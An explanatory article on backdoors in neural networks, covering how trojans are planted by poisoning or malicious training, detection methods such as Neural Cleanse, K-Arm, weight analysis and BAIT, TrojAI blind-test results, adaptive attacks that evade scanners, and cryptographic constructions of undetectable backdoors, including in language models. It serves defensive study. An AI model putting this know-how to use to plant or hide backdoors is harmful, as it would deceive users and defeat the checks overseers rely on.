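# Selecting backdoor-robust neural network models without trojan detection

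## Backdoors and the task of choosing a robust model

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. Most research on backdoors concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights. Training sets these weights from examples, and nobody can learn a trained network's rules by reading its weights the way a programmer reads source code.

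Someone who needs a trustworthy model can search each candidate for trojans and reject it if the search finds one. Alternatively, they can train, select, combine or repair models so that any backdoor does no harm, without determining whether one exists. Backdoors are still mostly a laboratory threat. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, at the close of the US government's TrojAI research programme, that hidden triggers had not yet turned up in real attacks, though the incentive to plant them grows as AI spreads into critical systems.

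### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a network to find and classify US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car, using 8,612 images and three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To simulate an attack, they copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, changed its label to "speed limit", and trained the same network design on the original and altered images together.

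The backdoored network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

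The yellow square in this attack is the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly, here 89.3%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 90.3%. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples, so an attacker who doctors 100 images out of 10,000 has a poisoning rate of 1%.

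A backdoor attack can succeed even when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Wu, Chen and colleagues, used poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. On a German traffic-sign dataset with 39,209 training images, that is 39 to about 3,900 doctored pictures. Reese and colleagues cite high attack success at 0.005% in other settings, which would be two pictures in the German dataset.

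A low ASR does not mean that a network classifies triggered inputs correctly. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 stop signs with stickers, labelling 900 of them "speed limit", 60 "stop" and 40 "warning". Its ASR is 90%, but its robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that it classifies correctly, is 6%. A defence could reduce the ASR to zero and leave the network labelling all 1,000 signs "warning". A sticker can also lower the accuracy of a network that has no backdoor. In a second experiment, where the attack aimed for any wrong label, Gu and colleagues found that the yellow square cut accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% in the network without a backdoor, and to 1.3% in the backdoored one.

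Triggers need not be stickers. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger as a function π that changes an input x only slightly and almost always produces the attacker's label:

d(π(x), x) ≤ ε₁ and P(f(π(x)) = y_t) ≥ 1 − ε₂

Here f is the model, y_t is the attacker's chosen label, d measures the distance between inputs, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small numbers. The ASR estimates 1 − ε₂. The definition suits small patches and faint overlays better than objects that already exist in the world. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives an example of a trigger that is a real object. A classifier separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but a backdoor makes it label anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. Any trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would notice the errors.

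### Why a good validation score is no evidence

Buyers usually check a model on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. This check rarely reveals a backdoor, because the trigger is rare. If a backdoor changes the model's answers only on triggered inputs, it lowers the score by at most the share of validation images that carry the trigger by accident. Suppose one sign in 100,000 happens to have a yellow square in the right place. A validation set of 10,000 images will then probably contain none, and the expected drop in the score is at most 0.001 percentage points. Chance variation in which images land in the set moves a score near 90% by about 0.3 points.

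The attacker also knows that the buyer will check the model's accuracy. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the buyer accepts a model only if its accuracy reaches a threshold, and meeting that threshold is one of the attacker's two design goals. Low accuracy is still a good reason to reject a model, but high accuracy doesn't distinguish an honest supplier's model from a competent attacker's.

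Choosing the candidate with the highest validation accuracy can lead to picking a backdoored model over a clean one. One of the backdoored sign classifiers, with a flower sticker as its trigger, scored 90.2% on clean images, while the network without a backdoor scored 90.0%. When Gu and colleagues adapted a US network to Swedish signs, the backdoored version reached 74.9% and the version without a backdoor 72.7%.

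### How a backdoor gets in

*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) traces the risk of backdoors to the data, training services and ready-made models that users take from third parties. Backdoors can also enter through the design of the network.

An attacker who poisons data supplies some of the training examples but does not otherwise interfere with the victim's training. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) considers datasets that engineers scrape from social media or crowdsource. For these datasets, the attacker's costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, because each batch needs accounts that get past moderation. Some attackers label their poisoned examples correctly, so a reviewer who compares pictures with labels finds nothing wrong.

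A malicious trainer has far more freedom than an attacker who can only poison the data. They can also change the training procedure, rig its random numbers or write the weights by hand. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It then sells that service to applicants.

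An attacker who can only poison the training data differs in kind from one who controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model learns the rule from those examples, then a defender with equally many correctly labelled examples, both triggered and untriggered, can learn it by running the same training. Such examples are hard to obtain in practice. The result also does not cover a trainer who tampers with the weights or the randomness. For that attacker, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

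Many users download a pre-trained model and adapt it with a little clean data of their own. This does not reliably remove a backdoor. In the Swedish experiment, Gu and colleagues retrained only the network's last layers, as is common, and accuracy still fell from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The attacker could make the backdoor more damaging in advance by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger. Amplifying them by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs.

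Finally, an attacker can publish code for a network whose architecture includes a trigger detector. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a backdoor survives retraining from scratch.

### Detecting, recovering, removing, neutralising

Work on backdoors has four aims that are easily confused. Trojan detection determines whether a model contains a backdoor. Trigger recovery identifies what activates it. Removal changes the model to eliminate the backdoor mechanism. The fourth aim is to obtain a model, or a system built around one, in which any backdoor has no effect.

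Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A buyer who learns that the sign classifier has a backdoor can refuse it, but still has no classifier. A buyer who recovers the trigger could train the model to ignore yellow squares, but other triggers may still work. Abad and colleagues found this in image classifiers. After several defences had reduced the ASR of the original trigger to the level of random guessing, other patterns that looked quite different still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They explain that a backdoored network maps many different pixel patterns to the same region of its internal representation, and that poisoned training leaves that region in place.

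Even clean networks fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes computed to cause an error. Abad and colleagues report that a standard adversarial attack aimed at the backdoor's label worked about as well as their own method, so part of the 90% may reflect this general weakness. They reply that both kinds of attack can push the network's internal state in the direction of the original trigger. Either way, a low ASR on the known trigger is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. After years of TrojAI evaluations, Reese and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

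Neutralising a backdoor requires less knowledge than any of this. The mechanism can stay in the weights as long as the user's answers no longer depend on it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) borrow a comparison with hand-washing, which removes germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none. Reese and colleagues warn, however, that mitigation always reduces clean accuracy to some extent, so the owner of a clean model loses accuracy for no benefit. Detection leaves a clean model unchanged but can miss a trojan.

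### Who is choosing, and what they control

The available methods depend on what the chooser controls. Some people train the model themselves on data they do not fully trust. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov work in this setting and assume that training takes place in a trusted environment. The attacker can only poison part of the data, and the person training the model controls everything else. That person can change the training settings, cap the number of examples from any one contributor, or train many models on different portions of the data and combine their predictions by voting.

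Other defenders have several finished models to choose from, perhaps from a public repository, but cannot see how they were made. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, work with as few as two such models. Their defender has white-box access, meaning access to the weights and architecture, and 20 to 50 clean examples per class, which is 860 to 2,150 images for the 43-class German traffic-sign dataset. The defense relies on differences between the models, since two unrelated attackers are unlikely to have planted the same backdoor in the same place. It loses this advantage if the suppliers colluded or trained on the same poisoned data. Li and colleagues also limit their claims to backdoors introduced through poisoned data, and a buyer who cannot see how a model was made cannot confirm that this condition holds.

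A buyer with one model from one supplier is in the weakest position. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a tax agency that buys a fraud-screening model with 90% accuracy, unaware that the vendor has hidden a list of favoured taxpayers in it. The agency has no other model to compare it with, and the vendor controlled all of the training. The agency may have only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs. It can try to clean the model if it has the weights, or correct the model's outputs if it does not. Training a replacement would solve the problem, but the agency outsourced the job because it lacked the expertise.

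### How strong a guarantee

Most defences are supported by tests in which researchers attack a model with known methods, apply the defence and report the remaining ASR. Wu and colleagues ran 8,000 evaluations with eight attacks and nine defences, but even tests this large cover only the attacks that researchers thought to include. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. An adaptive attack, whose designer knows the defence, is a harder test, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that several early defences failed it.

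A certificate is a proved bound on how much poisoning or input change a prediction withstands. For example, it might establish that the label of a particular photograph would stay the same if an attacker had altered any 50 of the training images. The guarantee covers every attack within the bound, including ones not yet invented, but none beyond it. Certification can require a lot of computation. RAB, one certified defence in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's comparison, requires an ensemble of 1,000 models.

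Certificates also bound how much a model's answers can change, but not how often they are wrong. Randomised smoothing, a common way to obtain certificates, replaces the model's answer on an input with its typical answer on many noisy copies of that input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, which makes the smoothed answer stable but wrong.

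The strongest guarantee is a proof that holds against any backdoor, under stated assumptions about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues give such proofs for certain mitigators, procedures that wrap or rebuild a model without looking for the backdoor. The proofs guarantee essentially the same results as those of a clean model chosen independently of the one supplied. They require the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest random sample. If the method tolerates an error rate of ε, the sample size grows as 1/ε², so a tolerance of 5% calls for a small multiple of 400 examples. The proofs also require the correct answers to follow a pattern of a known mathematical type, which the buyer generally has to assume.

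The validation score provides no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, but it does limit the share of ordinary inputs on which an attacker can have tampered with the answers. A mitigator can use this limit by querying the model at random inputs, where its answers are mostly correct. The main restriction is the assumption about the task. Existing proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a certain class of Boolean functions, and classifying photographs of traffic signs is very different from any of these.

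## Searching a finished model for every trojan

No existing proof covers photographs of traffic signs, so someone who has bought a single sign classifier may prefer to search for the trojan directly. Trigger inversion computes, for each label the classifier can output, the smallest change to the input that forces that label. An unusually small change suggests a planted trigger. This method requires white-box access, some clean images and a lot of computing time. Weight analysis usually takes much less computing time because it checks only the weights for traces of tampering.

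### Rebuilding a trigger for each label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gave trigger inversion its standard form. It is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every sign as a speed-limit sign takes large changes to the pictures, because the network relies on many features at once, but a change the size of the sticker is enough in a network with the yellow-sticker backdoor.

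They describe a trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original image x:

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a candidate label y_t, an optimiser adjusts m and Δ over the clean images to minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

Here f is the network, ℓ is a loss that shrinks as the network's output approaches y_t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. Without the second term, the optimiser could repaint the whole picture as a speed-limit sign. The weight λ sets how strongly larger masks are penalised. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during each run so that the trigger still made the network output y_t on more than 99% of the images.

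Repeating this for all N labels gives N mask sizes, s₁ to s_N. The outlier test then gives each label an anomaly index:

index of label i = |s_i − median(s)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. A label counts as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

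Suppose ten labels need masks of 14, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so the denominator is about 10.4. The 14-pixel label scores 57/10.4, or about 5.5, so the test flags it. The 60-pixel label scores only 1.1.

The researchers tested this on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. In the traffic-sign network, the optimiser rebuilt the attacker's 16-pixel white square in the right place, with a mask of 14.7. The match was much worse in two face-recognition networks whose attackers had designed the trigger around particular neurons. The original triggers covered about 3,500 pixels each, while the rebuilt ones covered 311 and 574 and sat elsewhere in the image. A small rebuilt trigger is good evidence of a weakness, but it may not match the trigger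 the attacker plans to use.

The test also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a backdoored network that recognised 1,283 people. It assumes that the attacker left most labels alone. An attacker who planted small triggers for more than half of the labels would lower the median trigger size, and the infected labels would no longer stand out.

### What an exhaustive search costs

A universal trigger makes the model assign the attacker's label to inputs of any class, so searching a model with N labels takes N optimisations, one for each possible target label. A label-specific trigger works on only one class. For example, it might make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs without affecting warning signs. Optimising over all classes at once can miss such a trigger, so the search has to cover every ordered pair of labels, which takes N × (N − 1) optimisations. The 43 classes of German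 traffic signs require 43 optimisations for universal triggers and 1,806 for label-specific ones. With 1,000 labels, the counts are 1,000 and 999,000.

Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label to search the network that recognizes 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor (GPU). Their largest networks, with 2,622 labels, took up to 17 days. These figures cover universal triggers only.

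In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) later timed the same method on networks trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. A universal scan took about 221,000 seconds, or 61 hours. At that rate, checking all 999,000 ordered pairs would take one GPU seven years. More GPUs would shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation.

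Even then, the search would cover every label but not every trigger. A mask and a pattern describe a patch or an overlay well, but they describe a colour filter badly and a real object seen from many angles even worse. The optimiser can also get stuck and miss a small trigger. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test.

### Dropping the unpromising labels

*Neural Cleanse* includes a faster version of its scan. The ranking of labels by trigger size mostly settled after about ten steps of optimisation, so the faster version stops early, keeps the 100 labels with the smallest triggers, and finishes optimising only those and 100 random labels for comparison. This cut the scan of the 1,283-person network from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the infected label.

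However, eliminating candidate labels just once, early in the optimisation, can discard the true target label. Shen and colleagues sampled trojaned image classifiers from the TrojAI competition and found that, after two rounds of optimisation, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of them. In one model, the target's trigger was still larger than many others in the fifth round.

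The K-Arm method is based on the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among K slot machines, choosing between machines that have paid well and machines barely tried. Each "arm" is one candidate label or one ordered pair of labels. The scanner first gives every arm two rounds of optimisation, then optimises one arm at a time. With probability 0.7 it picks the arm with the best score, which is higher for triggers that are already small or have been shrinking quickly. With probability 0.3 it picks an arm at random, so an arm that started badly can recover. The scanner stops when some trigger falls below a fixed size or time runs out.

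A quick screening step comes first, because running even two rounds on each of a million arms would take too long. Poisoned training images usually still contain the features of their original class. A network trained on them learns a faint association between those features and the attacker's label, so it scores that label higher even on clean images. The screen keeps a label only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. For a label-specific pair, the threshold is 90% of the victim class's images. On ImageNet, this cut 1,000 universal candidates to 20.

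On 14 ImageNet networks, half of them with universal backdoors, K-Arm with screening took 224 seconds per network and classified all of them correctly. *Neural Cleanse* took about a thousand times as long and classified 71% correctly. In the first TrojAI round, where the models had only five labels and *Neural Cleanse* could finish easily, K-Arm was still more accurate, at 90% compared with 72%.

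Shen and colleagues attribute the exhaustive search's lower accuracy to small natural features that behave like triggers, which a scanner eventually finds if it keeps optimising clean labels. For example, a dog's nose pasted onto a cat might make a classifier label the image "dog". To distinguish these features from planted backdoors, the researchers search in both directions between two classes. If the classes merely look alike, a small patch will turn either into the other, whereas a planted backdoor usually works one way only. Adding this test raised accuracy in the second to fourth rounds from 75–80% to 89–91%.

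K-Arm also misses some trojans. In about 10% of the sampled trojaned models, the search never ranked the true target label first, however long it ran. The method doesn't cover filters and other large triggers, and its screening step is vulnerable to an adaptive attack. When the researchers trained backdoored models with a penalty on the target label's score for clean images, detection fell from 100% to 70%, and to 40% with a stronger penalty. The attack lowered the models' clean accuracy from 80% to 71.4% and 65.5%, so a buyer with an accuracy threshold might well have rejected them. The researchers left attacks on the rest of the algorithm to future work.

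### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis treats trojan detection as an ordinary classification problem in which each example is a whole network. The defender collects many models, some clean and some deliberately trojaned, and summarises each one's weights in numbers such as averages, extremes and the singular values of each layer's weight matrix. The defender then trains a classifier to predict from these numbers whether a model has a trojan. Checking a new model takes one pass through this classifier and doesn't require running the model.

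In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used an even simpler version. They picked the 25 most informative layers and the 1,000 most informative weights within them, then fed those weights into a logistic regression. When all the models had started from the same public network, they first subtracted its weights so that only the changes remained.

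They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On five TrojAI rounds, their basic detector scored between 0.89 and 1.00. On a sixth round, where the test models had different triggers and training data from the example models, it scored 0.52.

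Nobody has a good explanation for why this works. Huster and colleagues tested whether trojaned networks have larger weights, as might be expected because they must react strongly to a small patch. The average sizes in trojaned and clean networks overlapped almost completely, yet a classifier given the size of each layer's weights still reached 64% accuracy. The signal is real but hard to interpret, and a positive result doesn't give the buyer a trigger to confirm it with.

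Neuron order is a further obstacle. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the thousandth weight of one need not correspond to the thousandth weight of the other. This matters most for networks trained from scratch. For one set of digit classifiers, sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting also helped detectors trained on one type of trigger and tested on another, which scored 0.83 to 1.00 with sorting and 0.45 to 0.63 without.

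The method generally needs about 50 example models with the same architecture as the suspect model. A single buyer therefore has little reason to use it, because anyone able to train 25 clean sign classifiers could use one of those instead. The method makes more sense for a repository or government laboratory that screens hundreds of similar models and can spread the work of training the examples across them.

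### A detector with a certificate

Most detectors come with test results but no guarantee. The certified backdoor detector (CBD) of Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) comes with a guarantee. It adds random noise to clean images from every class and records how often the suspect network gives each label. Noisy images tend to keep their own labels in a clean network, so no label dominates, but in a backdoored network the noise pushes images of many classes towards the attacker's label. CBD raises an alarm if the most dominant label's share is unusually high compared with the shares found in small clean networks that the defender trains.

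The certificate guarantees an alarm when the trigger is small enough and still works under enough noise. A separate probabilistic bound limits false alarms. Xiang and colleagues tested triggers whose size (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) was at most 0.75, with colour values running from 0 to 1. They could guarantee detection for 98% of the backdoored German traffic-sign networks, but for 40% of those trained on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

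Stickers are much larger on this scale. A 4-by-4-pixel square changes 48 colour values, and if each changes by 0.5, the size is about 3.5. The certificate therefore suits faint overlays better than stickers. It also covers only detection and does not bound how a model that passes will behave.

### How detectors did in blind tests

TrojAI is the largest test of these ideas. NIST, the US standards institute, trained clean and trojaned models, gave research teams some labelled examples, and ran the teams' programs on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially as models grew, and that weight analysis was faster and did best on small models with plenty of examples for comparison. The AUC figures below compare one weight-analysis pipeline with the results that the final report lists under trigger inversion.

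| TrojAI round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The gap is wide only for object detection, where the models were also the largest. The two game-playing results somewhat overstate how well trigger inversion works, because the team behind them described a method that measures how sensitive an agent's choices are to its inputs and does not explicitly rebuild a trigger. The strongest team's AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in earlier rounds with images and text, where inversion in the strict sense was the main tool.

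Running times differed far more than accuracy. The weight-analysis pipeline took about ten minutes to process all the models in a typical malware round, but 34 hours for the object detectors. Trigger inversion repeats its optimisation for every model. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners such as *Neural Cleanse* took 50 hours on average. An object detector proposes and labels many boxes in each picture, which multiplies the combinations to search. The Purdue University team's scanner, ODSCAN, concentrates on the most promising class pairs and boxes. It finished in a few hundred seconds with an AUC of 0.95.

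Even a detector with an AUC above 0.9 can give a buyer mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. In the early rounds, roughly half of the models had trojans. Suppose instead that a repository holds 1,000 models, of which 10 are trojaned, and that a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. It will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. For each false alarm, the buyer either loses a good model or has to investigate it more closely.

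NIST researchers got better results by combining detectors. For one image round, they merged 17 detectors from three teams and got a cross-entropy loss of 0.148, compared with roughly 0.23 for the best combination from a single team and 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. The teams' detectors evidently caught different trojans, but a buyer who combines them has to run them all.

### Detectors that only work at home

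The evaluators also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Although the task was nearly the same each time, one team's detector did well on the third round and poorly on the second and fourth. Some of another team's third-round entries also worked on the second round, but none worked on the fourth. That team's later entries transferred better, so exposure to more kinds of models seems to help. Within a round, several detectors scored much better on the labelled example models than on the hidden ones, which is usually a sign of overfitting.

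Extending trigger inversion from images to text meant changing almost every part of the optimisation, because the method adjusts a trigger gradually and words cannot be changed gradually. PICCOLO, a text scanner that came out of the programme, replaces each unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those. It reached an AUC of around 0.9 on several thousand language classifiers.

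Reese and colleagues report a finding that is more worrying for a buyer. Many detectors tolerated a change in the trojaned models' architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (EMNLP 2025), Yan, Mo and colleagues tested this sensitivity by varying how intensely they trained language models on the poisoned examples. Backdoors planted with either gentler or more aggressive training than the usual benchmark recipe were significantly harder to find. An attacker needs no special skill to change the training intensity, and may do it by accident. High scores on a benchmark whose trojans all come from one recipe are therefore weak evidence that a detector will find trojans made with another.

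An attacker can also deliberately make a backdoor harder to find. GRASP, an attack that TrojAI researchers devised to test their own methods, trains the backdoor so that the model's output changes less abruptly around triggered inputs. This removes the slope that gradient-based trigger inversion follows, but the backdoor still works.

### Clean models that look trojaned

A search can flag a model as trojaned even though nobody tampered with it. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who notices can exploit this. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities. As candidates, the evaluators picked out clean models that at least half of the teams had judged to be trojaned. These made up between 1% and 14% of the clean models, depending on the round. In the fifth round, which used text classifiers,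 they were 36 of the 252 clean models, and half of them had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews.

In some rounds, but not all, the misjudged models had also gone through stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input. This is a problem because a buyer looking for a robust model might well prefer one trained this way. The evaluators did not establish a cause for the pattern.

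They then computed small adversarial patches for both clean and trojaned traffic-sign models. Some of the patches for trojaned models reproduced the planted trigger. After the evaluators excluded these, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable, and no patch of the size and position used for real triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time. Planted triggers almost always worked. So natural and planted trojans seem to differ mainly in strength, at least for these images.

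A natural trojan is a false alarm if the buyer is trying to catch a dishonest supplier. But for a buyer who wants a classifier that strangers cannot manipulate, a trojan that works 60% of the time is a good reason to choose another model, whether or not someone planted it.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

Nearly all the trojans in these tests had a high ASR, because NIST left out models whose triggers were unreliable. A real attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works 20% of the time, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A weaker backdoor also needs fewer poisoned examples.

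The evaluators later tested whether detectors could find the discarded models. In a question-answering round, the official trojans had scored above 0.75 on a measure of how fully the trigger controlled the answer, while most of the discarded ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors performed almost as well on the discarded models, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

In the round with large language models, four teams had perfect detectors on the official test. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, these detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a perfect score on the official test did not carry over to weaker backdoors.

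### The case for searching language models

The strongest recent argument for searching comes from BAIT, the Purdue team's scanner for large language models. BAIT looks for the attacker's intended output rather than the trigger, because looking for the trigger in such a model is close to hopeless. LLaMA-2, the model in the TrojAI round, builds text from about 32,000 word fragments, or tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token triggers.

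The BAIT paper proves, under certain assumptions about the training, that a model trained to produce a fixed sentence when triggered keeps a strong link between the tokens of that sentence. If an ordinary prompt is followed by the sentence's first token, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the model continues in the same way whatever the prompt. This requires generating a short continuation from each of 32,000 starting tokens.

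On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, while five search methods adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. Three of the models were OpenAI systems that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. BAIT scored 1.00 in the TrojAI round, and did so again on its first attempt, without tuning, after NIST revised the test set. A second team also reached 1.00 by looking for text that the model had memorised unusually strongly. If most attackers plant fixed sentences with ordinary methods, scanning a downloaded model this way is well worth doing.

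Yet the executive summary of the same TrojAI report calls traditional detection for large language models "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The two findings can both hold because the competition covered a narrow range of trojans and models. Its trojans used random sentences of 5 to 20 words as both trigger and output, in models with seven billion parameters. The programme did not test larger models, reasoning models or agents. Reese and colleagues are concerned about triggers such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, and about outputs such as insecure code. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly vulnerable programs whenever a certain topic comes up produces different text each time, so BAIT has no fixed sentence to find.

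## When searching can and cannot succeed

BAIT looks for a fixed sentence in a model's output, so it has no such sentence to find when the model writes different insecure code each time. A better scanner might find some other trace, but whether such a scanner is possible depends partly on how the backdoor got into the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on planting backdoors, define undetectability by comparison with honest training. The malicious trainer runs an altered algorithm that produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the altered algorithm's models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some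 polynomial in the size of the model. Like most everyday cryptography, the proofs depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

The black-box result concerns a tester who can only query the model. It applies to any model and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the figures in a loan application, as its signature. It overrides the classifier only when the signature is valid, and ordinary applications contain no valid signature.

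Without the private key, nobody can efficiently find a single input on which the original and backdoored models disagree, even by reading the weights. Trigger inversion would therefore require forging a signature. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. Inspecting the weights might reveal that a signature checker is present, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it.

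Fine-tuning may not help either. It usually adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent, and the same paper proves that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is similar in size to the original.

In the white-box result, the tester sees the weights, the architecture and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. This result covers a much narrower range of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker trains honestly on the buyer's data but draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution. These weights look like ordinary random numbers but share a secret direction. Moving an input along that direction flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the classification.

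Telling these weights from honestly generated ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of one-hidden-layer network, under a different hardness assumption.

This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who can compare one triggered input with its original learns the key, because the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the key to the input. Training also changes the initial random weights of most networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive that.

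Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more serious objection to the lattice-based version in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The attacker therefore gains little from planting the backdoor, even though the tester cannot detect it.

### Deeper networks and other limits

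In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to any network that its trainer scrambles with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation before release. They also extended it to language models, where the trigger is hidden in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

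Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and allow many layers, but the network's first layer must compress n input numbers to m by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values.

The backdoor also works differently. The trainer knows a secret vector z, and adding z to any input x leaves the output almost unchanged:

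M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

An honestly trained network should give clearly different outputs for very different inputs. When it gives similar outputs instead, the inputs collide, and an attacker could use the collision to make a system miss something it should notice or match two things that don't belong together. In a test on pictures of ankle boots, the network placed a heavily altered boot much closer to the original than it placed another boot from the same category.

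Bogdanov and colleagues proved that when the first layer compresses n numbers to m, even a test with unlimited computing time has an advantage over guessing of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only under heavy compression. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain colliding inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer already knows one set of them, so a tester has almost no difference to detect.

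All these constructions are still some distance from the classifiers people buy, but the gap is narrowing. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2026 construction for pre-trained image classifiers, which comes with extensive experiments. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient test can detect it.

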